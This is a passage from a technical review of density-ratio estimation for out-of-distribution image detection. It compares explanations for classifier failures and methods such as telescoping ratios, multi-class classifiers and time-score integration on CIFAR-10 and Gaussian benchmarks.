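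Training accuracy doesn't reliably predict how well a classifier ranks new images. It measures how well the classifier separates ID training images from reference training images, while AUROC measures how well its scores separate new ID images from OOD images. A classifier can give the two training sets scores at opposite extremes and still give new ID images and OOD images the same distribution of scores.

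### The density chasm

In *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) use the term "density chasm" for a gap between two distributions that is too wide for a classifier to estimate their ratio well. They measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio over draws from the numerator (here, the ID distribution). In their experiments, classifiers usually estimated the ratio well when the divergence was below about 20 nats and often very badly when it was higher. At 20 nats, a typical ID image is about 500 million times more probable under the ID distribution than under the reference.

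Their simplest example uses two Gaussians centered at zero. The numerator has a standard deviation of $10^{-6}$ and the reference has a standard deviation of 1. The model of the ratio has a single adjustable number, $\theta$:

$$\log r(x) = \log 10^6 - e^{\theta}x^2.$$

The constant is exactly right, and the correct value of $e^\theta$ is about $5\times10^{11}$, so the model can represent the true ratio. A grid search found the value of $\theta$ with the lowest loss, but with 10,000 samples from each distribution, this value was far from the correct one.

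The cause is a lack of reference samples near zero. Among 10,000 draws from the reference, the closest to zero is typically about $10^{-4}$ away, or roughly a hundred numerator standard deviations. Once $e^\theta$ is large enough to give that draw a low ratio, raising it further hardly changes the loss. For a typical set of draws, the loss is lowest when $e^\theta$ is a few billion, about a hundredth of its correct value. The average loss at these two values differs by only a few millionths of a nat.

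Collecting more data helps slowly. Ten times as many samples bring the closest one about ten times nearer to zero, which raises the estimate of $e^\theta$ by a factor of nearly a hundred. Because $\theta$ is on a log scale, its error shrinks by roughly the same amount each time the sample grows tenfold. Rhodes and colleagues observed that error fell only linearly as the data grew exponentially. They found the same pattern with the NWJ loss (named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan) and with squared error on the classifier's probabilities, so switching to either does not avoid the problem. The KL divergence in this example is only 13.3 nats, so the figure of 20 is a rule of thumb rather than a sharp limit.

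In higher dimensions, the estimates also barely rise as the true divergence grows. Srivastava, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy*, trained a binary classifier on pairs of 320-dimensional Gaussians. It estimated the divergence as 23 nats when the true value was 80, and as 25 nats when it was 240. Once a classifier's log ratio on a training sample reaches 20, its loss on that sample is about two billionths of a nat, so a higher ratio would barely reduce the loss.

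These errors affect the magnitude of the scores, but in the one-dimensional example they don't change the order. The score falls as $x$ moves away from zero for every value of $\theta$, so the ranking and the nearly perfect AUROC stay the same. A chasm can lower the AUROC only if the model can produce different rankings with nearly the same loss. Image networks are flexible enough to do this, but the chasm doesn't determine which ranking they will learn.

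A gap between the datasets also cannot explain why one classifier worked and the other failed, since both studies used CIFAR-10 and 300,000 cleaned Tiny Images. The one relevant difference may be that the 2022 study added ID images to the reference. Mixing in ID images puts a ceiling on the density ratio, which also limits the KL divergence. With a ceiling of 7, for example, the divergence cannot exceed $\log 7$, or 1.95 nats. Mixing therefore prevents this kind of large gap, but it is unclear whether the 2026 classifiers used it.

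Even so, a large gap between the CIFAR-10 and Tiny Images distributions is an unlikely cause of the near-chance results on CIFAR-100. With such a gap, a classifier should easily recognize new Tiny Images as reference images. CIFAR-100 also comes from Tiny Images, so many of its images should get low ratios too.

### Train-loss hacking

Kato and Teshima describe a kind of overfitting that does not require a wide gap. It can occur with the least-squares loss, $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r^2] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[r]$. With unlimited data, a network cannot raise $r$ on ID images alone, because the reference distribution also produces similar images and the first term penalizes high values on them. In a finite training set, however, the two averages are taken over different images, so a flexible network can assign a ratio of $M$ to every ID training image and zero to every reference training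 image. The loss is then $-M$, which the network can lower without limit by increasing $M$.

The logistic loss cannot fall below zero, but training still lowers it by pushing $M$ toward infinity. Capping the output does not help, because training then pushes the output for every ID training image to the cap. All losses in the Bregman family have this problem, because the term for ID images always falls as $r$ rises. Kato and Teshima call the result train-loss hacking.

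This overfitting can change the ranking of new images. The network learns the extreme values for individual training images. A new ID image gets a high ratio only if the network treats it like one of those images, which the loss does not guarantee.

Their correction assumes that the true ratio has an upper bound. Choose a constant $C$ such that the ratio never exceeds $1/C$. Then $p_{\text{ref}}(x) \ge C\,p_{\text{ID}}(x)$ for every image, so the reference average of any non-negative function is at least $C$ times its ID average. Now add and subtract $\tfrac C2\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[r^2]$ in the least-squares loss:

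$$\Big(\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r^2] - \tfrac C2\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[r^2]\Big) + \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\tfrac C2 r^2 - r\big].$$

The expression in parentheses cannot be negative when it is computed from the true distributions. On a training set, it becomes negative when the network has raised the ratios of ID training images without raising those of similar reference images. The corrected loss replaces negative values with zero. In the version that Kato and Teshima recommend, when the expression is negative for a batch, the network is instead updated to increase it.

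With the correction, overfitting can still lower the loss, but only to a limit. The last term is lowest at $r = 1/C$, so the corrected loss cannot fall below $-1/(2C)$. A network that outputs $1/C$ for every ID training image and zero for every reference training image still reaches this minimum. The benefit must therefore come partly from how the correction changes the course of training.

### Experiments with the correction

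Kato and Teshima first trained a small convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 vehicles as the ID set and 1,000 unlabeled images of vehicles and animals as the reference. They give the largest possible ratio as 2, so the KL divergence is at most 0.69 nats and there is no large gap between the two distributions. Without the correction, the least-squares training loss fell faster than with it, but the test AUROC either dropped or failed to rise. Capping the output did not fix this. The logistic loss had the same problem, though it seemed more robust than the other losses.

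They then treated one class as ID and the other nine as OOD. The denominator was the density of the unlabeled test data, as in the method of Hido and colleagues. The table shows the mean AUROC of small convolutional networks over the ten choices of ID class. The log loss in the last column comes from research on learning from positive and unlabeled examples.

| Dataset | Least squares, uncorrected | Least squares, corrected | Log loss, corrected |
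|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.752 | 0.909 | 0.929 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.965 | 0.984 | 0.989 |
| MNIST | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.998 |

The correction helped a lot on CIFAR-10 but hardly at all on MNIST, where there was little left to improve. Network size mattered much less. With a wide residual network, the corrected least-squares loss averaged 0.908 on CIFAR-10, almost the same as with the small network. These results are not comparable with the usual OOD benchmarks, because the test data also served as the reference.

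The detector's performance can depend heavily on $C$, the assumed upper bound on the density ratio. On five of the CIFAR-10 classes, with the same images and network, the mean AUROC was 0.889 when $C$ was 3 but only 0.505, about chance, when $C$ was 1. With $C = 1$, a network that gives every image a ratio of 1 already reaches the lowest possible loss, so training doesn't push it to tell images apart.

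The bound seems to act more like a tuning parameter than an estimate of the true maximum. One tenth of the test images were ID, so the true ratio could be as high as 10, but a bound of 10 scored lower (0.850) than a bound of 3 (0.889).

A synthetic test shows even more clearly that a network can overfit when the two distributions are close. Kato and Teshima drew 1,000 samples from each of two Gaussians whose means differed by 1 in a single dimension, a divergence of only half a nat. In 50 dimensions, the uncorrected network had a mean squared error of 8.7, and the best corrected one had 1.6. Assigning every point a ratio of 1 would give an error of 1.7 over the reference distribution. The correction prevented the worst overfitting, but the network had still learned very little about the ratio.

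Srivastava and colleagues got poor results with the correction on widely separated Gaussians. When the true divergence was 100 nats, the corrected method estimated 1.60, while an ordinary classifier estimated 29. An average log ratio of 1.60 corresponds to a ratio of about 5, so the assumed upper bound may have limited the estimate. The method is therefore unsuitable for measuring large divergences, but a bound on the ratio doesn't necessarily make a ranking worse.

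Of the four explanations, overfitting could most easily explain the conflict between the two studies. It depends on the network, the noise, the length of training and the content of the reference set, so it can affect one classifier and not another trained on the same images. The noise and ID mixing in the 2022 study both make memorization harder.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation less well. Kato and Teshima's uncorrected networks averaged 0.752, far above the 2026 results, although their task was easier because the reference contained the test images. Kato and Teshima also found the logistic loss more resistant to overfitting than other losses, but the five direct losses in the 2026 benchmark gave results within 0.01 of one another.

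### Test images far from both training sets

Srivastava and colleagues study how classifiers score samples from regions their training data did not cover. Their main demonstration uses chains of classifiers, where each classifier trains on two neighboring distributions but must later score samples from every distribution in the chain. They show that each classifier was accurate on samples like its training data and much less accurate on samples from the two ends of the chain.

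A single classifier faces the same shift in OOD detection. One of their examples has a numerator with mean −1 and standard deviation 0.08, and a reference with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.15. The exact log ratio is approximately

$$11.4 - 245x - 55.9x^2.$$

The true log density ratio averages 200 nats over the numerator distribution, but a binary classifier trained on 100,000 samples estimated 22. Distribution shift does not cause this part of the error, which occurs on samples from the numerator itself. But the classifier's estimates were also wrong across a much wider interval, from −12 to 12, most of which contains no training data.

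The straight line $7.2 - 14.5x$ separates the two distributions with an average loss of a few billionths of a nat, but it misranks points near $x=-6$. Its value is about 22 at the center of the numerator and −22 at the center of the reference. At $x=-6$ it gives a score of 94, well above the scores of the ID samples, while the exact log ratio is −530. An OOD set near −6 would therefore have an AUROC close to 0 under the line and close to 1 under the exact ratio. Unlike in the earlier example with a narrow reference, the exact ratio ranks such a point correctly here, but using it instead of the line would barely reduce the training loss.

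If this explanation is right, scores should be erratic on images unlike either training set. This may be why the LSUN results are inconsistent when enlarged crops are the reference.

Distance from the training data does not explain the near-OOD conflict well. CIFAR-100 and the reference come from the same collection, so the classifier has seen many similar images. If distance were the main problem, the 2026 classifiers should have had more trouble with MNIST than with CIFAR-100.

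### Easy cues

A classifier may also learn a real difference between its two training sets that is unrelated to how ID and OOD images differ. Yadin and colleagues describe the extreme case, a classifier that separates photographs from random noise. It reaches very high accuracy before it has learned anything meaningful about photographs, and then its weights almost stop changing.

To see why, describe an image by a cue $c$, such as its sharpness, and its content $s$. The log ratio splits into two parts:

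$$\log\frac{p_{\text{ID}}(c,s)}{p_{\text{ref}}(c,s)} = \log\frac{p_{\text{ID}}(c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(c)} + \log\frac{p_{\text{ID}}(s\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(s\mid c)}.$$

Suppose the cue contributes 10 nats toward the correct class for every training image and the content contributes another 3. A network that has learned only the cue has a loss of 0.000045 nats per image, and learning the content would lower it by about 0.000043. Without the cue, learning the content would lower the loss from 0.693 to 0.049. The cue therefore makes the drop in loss from learning the content about 15,000 times smaller.

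A network that relies on the cue will rank images by it. If OOD images have the same cue values as ID images, they get the same scores, and the AUROC is close to 0.5. If the cue has other values in an OOD set, the AUROC can be anywhere between 0 and 1. The classifier can make this ranking error even when it perfectly separates new reference images from new ID images.

Two of Bitterwolf and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Uniform noise failed as a reference, and detection was poor when ID and reference images were resized differently.

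A harder task does not always solve the problem. Yadin and colleagues trained a network to identify which of about a thousand levels of noise a CIFAR-10 image contained. With cross-entropy alone, it was right only 7% of the time, so the task was not too easy. Its output was accurate near the correct noise level but too high for distant levels, and did not fall steadily with distance as it should have.

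These errors barely affected the loss. A second network, trained with an additional loss on its gradients, had a cross-entropy of 4.37, compared with 4.49 for the first. Yadin and colleagues then used each network's outputs to compute the density of CIFAR-10 test images. The second network's result was 3.38 bits per dimension, while the first's was 8.27, which is worse than the 8 bits obtained by treating every pixel value as equally likely. Two networks with nearly the same classification loss can therefore imply very different densities. The experiment compares noise levels rather than ID and OOD images, so it does not measure the effect on AUROC.

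An easy cue could explain the conflict between the two studies only if it was present in just one of them. Both used Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-10, so differences in resizing should be small. But compression, storage or preprocessing could still have left traces in one set of files. If the 2026 classifiers used the weaker noise setting in the public code, these traces would have been easier to detect than in 2022.

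### Telling the causes apart

Testing the saved classifiers on unseen Tiny Images, as suggested earlier, and on CIFAR-100 could narrow down the cause. The four explanations make different predictions:

| Cause | Main error | New Tiny Images against new CIFAR-10 images | CIFAR-100 against new CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density chasm | Magnitude | High AUROC | Probably high |
| Train-loss hacking | Order | Low AUROC | Low |
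| Distance from training data | Order, on unusual images | High AUROC | Probably high |
| Easy cue | Order | High AUROC | Low if CIFAR-100 has the same cue as CIFAR-10 |

A low AUROC in both tests would suggest overfitting, while a high AUROC in the first and a low one in the second would suggest that the network learned a cue. Adding stronger noise to both training sets could then help show whether the cue lies in fine image detail. The causes can also occur together, for example if a network learns a cue first and then memorizes the remaining difficult images.

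Another check is the average ratio on new reference images, which should be close to 1. Kato and Teshima tracked this average during training. An average far from 1 shows that the ratios have the wrong magnitudes, but an average of 1 does not guarantee that they rank images correctly. For example, a network that gives every image a ratio of 1 has the correct average but an AUROC of 0.5.

### Why tables of data are easier

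Classification against random noise is more useful on data with few dimensions. Tan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity*, applied NCE to four real datasets with 4 to 23 features, including census and credit records. They wanted to find small changes to a person's record that would reverse a classifier's decision but keep the record plausible, so that different classifiers would agree on it.

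For a network trained to recognize the ordinary classes plus one class of uniform noise, the difference between the outputs for a class and for noise estimates the log density of that class, up to a constant. On the census data, disagreement among seven other classifiers rose sharply as this density score fell. On the credit data, disagreement also generally rose, but less regularly. Without the density score, the share of classifiers that accepted the changed record fell from 0.901 to 0.815 on the census data and from 0.662 to 0.495 on a small dataset of blood donors.

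This evidence is indirect, because classifiers can agree with one another without ranking inputs correctly by density. Still, it contrasts with the failure of uniform noise as a reference for CIFAR-10. One possible explanation is the number of dimensions. If realistic values fill half of the noise range in every dimension, one noise sample in 16 lands in the realistic region with 4 features. With 23 features it is about one in 8 million, and with the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image it is about one in $10^{925}$.

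Dimension may not be the only reason. Tan and colleagues also trained their network to predict the ordinary classes, and they credit this with reducing overfitting. Class labels also improved the density ratios that Bitterwolf and colleagues' shared network estimated on images. Tan and colleagues still regard very high-dimensional data as a difficult next step, and suggest estimating density from pretrained features instead.

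### What error bounds guarantee

Kato and Teshima prove that, under certain conditions, the error of their corrected estimator falls almost as fast as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the size of the smaller training set. Halving the error then takes a little more than four times as many images. The result assumes that the ratio is bounded and that the network can represent it exactly. Under these assumptions, the number of images needed appears to grow far more slowly than the exponential growth caused by a density chasm.

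The size of the ratio also matters. A related bound on the Bregman divergence contains terms proportional to the largest value of the loss, which for least squares is at least half the square of the largest ratio. That is about 25 if the largest ratio is 7, but about $10^{17}$ if it is $e^{20}$. With 50,000 ID images, the bound would be meaningless in the second case.

In their survey *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) say that more recent theory extends such results to other kinds of deep networks and to dependent data. They also warn against treating missing coverage as merely high variance. Limiting extreme values can stabilize the estimates, but it can't add information that the data don't contain.

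This limitation is especially important for OOD detection, because the $1/\sqrt n$ result concerns the average error over the reference distribution. Let $\hat r$ be the estimated ratio, and suppose that the OOD density is never more than $B$ times the reference density. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}\big[(\hat r-r^*)^2\big] \le B\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[(\hat r-r^*)^2\big].$$

For CIFAR-100 with Tiny Images as the reference, $B$ may be moderate, so an estimate with low error on the reference could also have low error on CIFAR-100. For handwritten digits, $B$ is probably enormous or infinite, so the estimated ratio could be almost exact on every reference image and still be completely wrong on the digits.

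## Do intermediate distributions repair the estimate?

A classifier can learn little about the density ratio between two distributions if they are so far apart that separating them is easy. One proposed repair is to place intermediate distributions between them, which makes each comparison harder and more informative. These methods estimate large ratios much more accurately than a single classifier does. Whether they improve OOD detection is less clear, because two collections of photographs may not be far apart.

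### A chain of classifiers

Call the reference distribution $p_0$ and the in-distribution (ID) one $p_m$, and let $p_1,\dots,p_{m-1}$ lie between them. Then

$$\frac{p_{\text{ID}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)} = \frac{p_m(x)}{p_{m-1}(x)}\cdot\frac{p_{m-1}(x)}{p_{m-2}(x)}\cdots\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)},$$

because every intermediate density appears once above a fraction line and once below. In telescoping density ratio estimation (TRE), Rhodes and colleagues train a classifier for each pair of neighbors and add the log ratios. They need only samples from the intermediate distributions, which they make by blending random pairs:

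$$x_k = \sqrt{1-\beta_k^2}\;x_{\text{ref}} + \beta_k\,x_{\text{ID}}.$$

The weight $\beta_k$ rises from 0 to 1 along the chain. The classifiers share most of their parameters, and training minimizes the average of their logistic losses.

Suppose the reference is a Gaussian with mean 0, the ID distribution has mean 8.94, and both have variance 1. The KL divergence is $8.94^2/2$, or 40 nats, and the best possible classifier makes about four mistakes per million samples. Three intermediate Gaussians with means 2.24, 4.47 and 6.71 reduce the divergence between neighbors to 2.5 nats. The best classifier for two neighbors is wrong 13% of the time, so the training data contain many informative examples.

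The four gaps add up to only 10 nats, because each KL divergence averages the log ratio over a different distribution. To get the full ratio, we have to add the log ratios at the same point. At the center of the ID distribution they are:

| Means of the two neighbors | Gap in training (nats) | Log ratio at $x = 8.94$ |
|---|---|---|
| 8.94 and 6.71 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6.71 and 4.47 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 4.47 and 2.24 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
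| 2.24 and 0 | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| Sum | 10 | 40 |

At $x = 8.94$, the classifier for means 2.24 and 0 contributes almost half of the total log ratio, even though this point is 6.7 standard deviations from the mean of the nearer of its two training distributions. Each true log ratio is a straight line in $x$. If every classifier learns a line that is correct at the midpoint between its two means but 10% too steep, the errors at $x = 8.94$ are 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 nats, which add up to 4 nats.

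Errors that vary between images can also change how the images rank. Suppose the true log ratios of two images differ by 1 nat, and each classifier adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats to each image's estimate. With four classifiers, the images end up in the wrong order 24% of the time. With sixteen classifiers that are no more accurate, this rises to 36%. A longer chain therefore helps only if the individual errors shrink fast enough as classifiers are added.

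Intermediate distributions did repair the estimate in Rhodes and colleagues' experiments. On the narrow Gaussian that a single classifier estimated badly, their method, TRE, was more accurate with 100 samples than the single classifier was with 100,000. TRE also gave accurate estimates of up to 80 nats for Gaussians in 320 dimensions. Rhodes and colleagues knew that each classifier has to score inputs unlike its training data, but they saw no harm from this and suggested that the shared weights help.

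### One classifier for all the distributions

Srivastava and colleagues found that this mismatch can cause large errors. In their one-dimensional example, the true divergence was 200 nats, but a single classifier estimated 22 and TRE estimated 136.

Their alternative is a single classifier with one class for each distribution. It has an output $h_i(x)$ for class $i$ and turns the outputs into probabilities with a softmax. If all classes are equally common, the ideal probability of class $i$ is $p_i(x)/\sum_j p_j(x)$. Dividing the probability of the ID class by that of the reference class cancels the sum and leaves

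$$\log\frac{p_{\text{ID}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)} = h_{\text{ID}}(x) - h_{\text{ref}}(x).$$

The auxiliary distributions provide training data for both outputs, although they do not appear in this formula. Because both outputs train on samples from every class, the formula holds wherever at least one of the distributions has positive density. The auxiliary distributions don't have to form a chain. With one broad, heavy-tailed distribution covering both endpoints, the estimate in the 200-nat example was 203 nats.

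The multi-class method also did well on most of the high-dimensional Gaussians:

| Dimensions | True value (nats) | Single classifier | TRE | Multi-class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 11 | 15 | 19 |
| 40 | 100 | 29 | 34 | 120 |
| 160 | 40 | 21 | 34 | 39 |
| 320 | 80 | 23 | 73 | 88 |
| 320 | 240 | 25 | 100 | 217 |

TRE was about as accurate as the other method at 80 nats, where the two Gaussians had the same mean. It was much less accurate than the other method at 100 and 240 nats, where the means differed.

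The two groups' results for TRE also conflict on a task with grids of handwritten characters, where a simple classifier identifies the characters from the learned features. Rhodes and colleagues reported an accuracy above 97%, but Srivastava and colleagues got at most 91% for grids of four characters and 85% for grids of nine. Their own method reached almost 100%. TRE's success seems to depend on details of training.

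The multi-class formula holds for an ideal classifier, but a real one can still get the ratio wrong where only an auxiliary distribution has much density. Suppose an image's density under the auxiliary distribution is $e^{20}$ times its density under either the ID or the reference distribution. The correct probabilities of the ID and reference classes are then about two billionths each, so a large error in their ratio hardly changes the loss. In the Gaussian tests, the classifier's outputs were quadratic functions, which can represent the true log ratio exactly. Fitting a quadratic in one region also determines its values in others, whereas the outputs of a deep network trained on photographs are not constrained in this way.

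### Classifying noise levels

Yadin and colleagues tested the multi-class idea on photographs. Their classification diffusion model is a classifier that predicts how much noise an image contains. It has one class for clean CIFAR-10 images, one for pure Gaussian noise and about a thousand in between, which serve as auxiliary distributions. The model estimates densities poorly when trained with cross-entropy alone, so having many closely spaced classes is not enough to make the estimates accurate.

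Their repair is to train the network to remove noise as well. Write a noisy image as $x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$, where $x_0$ is the clean image and $\varepsilon$ the noise, and let $F(x,t)$ be the log probability of the pure-noise class minus that of level $t$. For an ideal classifier, the best prediction of the noise is

$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\mid x_t = x] = \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\big(\nabla_x F(x,t) + x\big).$$

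The noise therefore provides a known target for the gradient of the log ratio with respect to the pixels. Training adds the squared error in predicting this target to the cross-entropy. The network then has a target for each of the 3,072 pixel values, in addition to the single class label per image.

Training on noise prediction alone doesn't work either. Adding a constant to the output for one noise level leaves the gradient unchanged, so the network can't learn how the levels compare. Trained this way, it scored 9.32 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 3.38 when trained with both losses. Spacing the noise levels differently improved the second score to 2.89. The network also generated recognizable CIFAR-10 images, which TRE had failed to do.

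One evaluation of the network gives the ratio of the image density to the density of Gaussian noise. Since the noise density has a known formula, this ratio gives an estimate of the image density, which is a poor score for detecting house numbers. Yadin and colleagues mention OOD detection as a possible use but did not test it. A ratio to the density of Tiny Images would require a second network trained on that set. Subtracting the two log densities would cancel the noise term, but not necessarily the networks' errors.

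### From steps to a continuous path

Choi, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Density Ratio Estimation via Infinitesimal Classification*, let the number of steps in TRE go to infinity. Their method, DRE-∞, uses a continuous path of distributions $p_t$, where $p_0$ is the reference and $p_1$ the ID distribution. The sum of log ratios becomes an integral:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{ID}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial}{\partial t}\log p_t(x)\,dt.$$

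The integrand is the time score, the rate at which the log density of a fixed image changes along the path. In the Gaussian example, if the mean moves from 0 to 8.94 at constant speed, the time score at $x = 8.94$ is $80(1-t)$, which falls from 80 to 0 and integrates to 40.

A network $s(x,t)$ learns the time score by minimizing its squared error. The true time score is unknown, but expanding the square and integrating by parts over $t$ removes it from everything except a constant. This leaves

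$$2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[s(x,0)] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[s(x,1)] + \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x\sim p_t}\Big[2\,\frac{\partial s(x,t)}{\partial t} + s(x,t)^2\Big],$$

which requires only samples and the network. (Choi and colleagues also allow different weights for different times.) The link to classification is that the ideal classifier between $p_t$ and the slightly later $p_{t+\Delta t}$ outputs

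$$\frac12 + \frac14\,\frac{\partial \log p_t(x)}{\partial t}\,\Delta t.$$

For a time score of 80 and a step of 0.001, this is 0.52, so the two distributions are almost impossible to tell apart.

DRE-∞ needs only one network for the whole path, but scoring an image takes one evaluation for each time point in the numerical integral. The mismatch between training and use also remains, because halfway along the path the network trains on blended images but has to estimate the time score of an unblended test image.

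### Adding noise and choosing the path

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dequantified Diffusion-Schrödinger Bridge for Density Ratio Estimation*, add noise to the blends. Their method, D³RE, uses

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_{\text{ref}} + \beta_t x_{\text{ID}} + \sigma_t z, \qquad \sigma_t^2 = \gamma^2 t(1-t) + (\alpha_t^2+\beta_t^2)\,\varepsilon,$$

where $z$ is standard Gaussian noise, $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 to 0 and $\beta_t$ rises from 0 to 1. The part with $\gamma$ is zero at both ends and widens the distributions in between. It addresses what Chen and colleagues call the support chasm, where the two endpoint distributions have almost no region in common.

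The $\varepsilon$ term also blurs the endpoints, much like the noise Zhang and colleagues added to both training sets of their classifier. Without this term, the blends around a given ID image shrink to a single point as $t$ approaches 1, and the log density there changes faster and faster. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the average size of the time score then grows without limit. The blur keeps this average bounded, but the method then estimates the ratio of the blurred densities. The method can also pair similar samples from the two sets instead of random ones.

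In theory, every smooth path between the same endpoints gives the same ratio. In practice the path matters a great deal, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *A Minimum Variance Path Principle*. They point out that the network's true squared error equals the computable loss plus a term that depends only on the path:

$$V = \int_0^1 \operatorname{Var}_{x\sim p_t}\!\Big[\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\log p_t(x)\Big]\,dt.$$

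Earlier methods fix the path in advance and can ignore $V$. The minimum-variance method instead gives $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ flexible shapes and adjusts them during training to reduce $V$. For the noisy blends in $d$ dimensions, it uses the formula

$$\int_0^1\left(\frac d2\left(\frac{(\sigma_t^2)'}{\sigma_t^2}\right)^{2} + \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \alpha_t'\,x_{\text{ref}}+\beta_t'\,x_{\text{ID}}\rVert^2}{\sigma_t^2}\right)dt,$$

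where a prime means the rate of change in $t$. The formula penalizes paths that change the blend quickly where the noise is weak. It is really an upper limit on $V$, because it treats the two images behind each blend as known.

A smaller $V$ doesn't guarantee a more accurate ratio. On every path, an ideal network has a computable loss of exactly $-V$, so its true error is zero. Chen and colleagues therefore call their method a heuristic. The method can still help real networks, because a steadier time score may be easier to learn.

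On 160-dimensional Gaussians with a true value of 40 nats, five fixed paths gave estimates from 31.5 to 41.7. The learned path gave 40.6 when $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ had to sum to 1, but 37.2 when their squares had to sum to 1. The best fixed path was more accurate than the learned path that gave 37.2, so the user still has to make some of the choice.

### An integral in closed form

OS-DRE, the method of *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation*, avoids numerical integration. It writes the time score as a sum of $K$ fixed bumps in time, $g_k(t)$, whose heights $h_k(x)$ come from the network:

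$$s(x,t) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} h_k(x)\,g_k(t), \qquad \log\frac{p_{\text{ID}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} h_k(x)\,\bar g_k, \qquad \bar g_k = \int_0^1 g_k(t)\,dt.$$

The areas $\bar g_k$ have exact formulas. One of the bump shapes, $\sigma^2/((t-c)^2+\sigma^2)$ with center $c$ and width $\sigma$, has area $\sigma[\arctan((1-c)/\sigma) + \arctan(c/\sigma)]$, which is 0.275 for $c = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 0.1$. Sine and cosine waves over whole periods would not work here because their areas are zero, so only a constant component would contribute to the ratio.

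The methods differ in how many network evaluations they need to score an image:

| Method | What the network learns | Evaluations per image |
|---|---|---|
| Single classifier | The whole log ratio | 1 |
| TRE | Log ratios of neighbors | 1 per step in the chain |
| Multi-class classifier | One output per distribution | 1 |
| Classification diffusion | One output per noise level | 1 |
| DRE-∞, D³RE, minimum-variance path | The time score | 1 per time point |
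| OS-DRE | Heights of the bumps | 1 |

After training, OS-DRE's score is a fixed weighted sum of network outputs, much like the logit of an ordinary classifier. A classifier with the same network could represent essentially the same scores, so any advantage OS-DRE has over it must come from training.

### Accurate ratios and good rankings

Most evidence for these methods comes from estimating mutual information, an average log ratio, between Gaussian variables, for which the true value is known. The OS-DRE study reports these mean squared errors:

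| Method | Evaluations | 10 nats | 20 nats | 30 nats | 40 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRE-∞ | 2 | 73.91 | 283.52 | 614.62 | 1215.69 |
| DRE-∞ | 200 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 3.31 |
| D³RE | 200 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 9.36 | 57.28 |
| OS-DRE, Gaussian bumps | 1 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 2.30 |
| OS-DRE, inverse multiquadric bumps | 1 | 0.11 | 1.56 | 5.86 | 0.47 |
| OS-DRE, Matérn bumps | 1 | 0.09 | 18.30 | 208.98 | 456.11 |

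A single evaluation of OS-DRE can match 200 evaluations of DRE-∞, but only with a suitable bump shape. With the less smooth Matérn bumps, its typical error at 40 nats is about 21 nats. The number of bumps also affects the error in a way that is hard to predict. At 10 nats, the mean absolute error was 0.11 with 300 bumps and 0.46 with 400.

These results provide little evidence about OOD detection, because an estimator can get the average log ratio right and still rank images badly. The task also averages only over samples from the numerator distribution, while a detector has to score images from a third distribution.

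In the published results, a method can estimate the density ratio less accurately and still detect OOD images better. At 40 nats, D³RE's typical error was about 7.6 nats and DRE-∞'s was only 1.8, yet D³RE was far better at near-OOD detection with CIFAR-10 as ID (0.85 against 0.59).

A second common test measures the likelihood of tabular data. The reference distribution is a Gaussian with a known density, so multiplying that density by the estimated ratio gives a density for the data. On BSDS300, a set of small image patches, OS-DRE had an average negative log-likelihood of −218 (lower is better). The minimum-variance path had −144, and the best fixed path in the same study had −132.

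These figures are hard to interpret because the estimated density need not integrate to one. Adding 10 to every log ratio would improve the result by 10 nats without making the ratios more accurate. Among the baselines in the OS-DRE study, DRE-∞ scored −131 on BSDS300 with two evaluations and −90 with 200, and D³RE scored −150 and −74. Lower is better on this test, so both methods scored better with the cruder integral, which shows that a low value can also reflect errors in the estimate.

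### Do two sets of photographs need a path?

Rhodes and colleagues' experiment on the MNIST handwritten digits suggests that intermediate distributions matter less when the reference already resembles the data. With a Gaussian as the reference, a single classifier's density estimate scored 1.96 bits per dimension, and TRE's scored 1.39. With a neural density model of the digits as the reference, both scored 1.09.

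Tiny Images is much closer to CIFAR-10 than Gaussian noise is. If one reference image in 1,000 came from the ID distribution, the KL divergence would be at most 6.9 nats, well below the 20 or so at which a density chasm tends to appear. Cleaning the reference set removes some of this overlap, so the actual divergence is unknown, but mixing the ID images into the reference set, as in the 2022 study, keeps it small.

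A path between two sets of photographs also creates a problem at its midpoint, where each training image is a blend of a CIFAR-10 picture and a web picture. In the OS-DRE experiments on CIFAR, the noise added there has a standard deviation of at most 0.087, which is too weak to hide either picture. Test images are not blends, so the network has to extrapolate for much of the integral.

The choice of training times makes this mismatch worse. The OS-DRE study draws $t$ from a distribution with a median of 0.40. Only about 0.04% of the draws exceed 0.95, so the score-matching loss almost never uses a nearly pure ID image. The optional logistic loss would supply such images, if the CIFAR runs used it.

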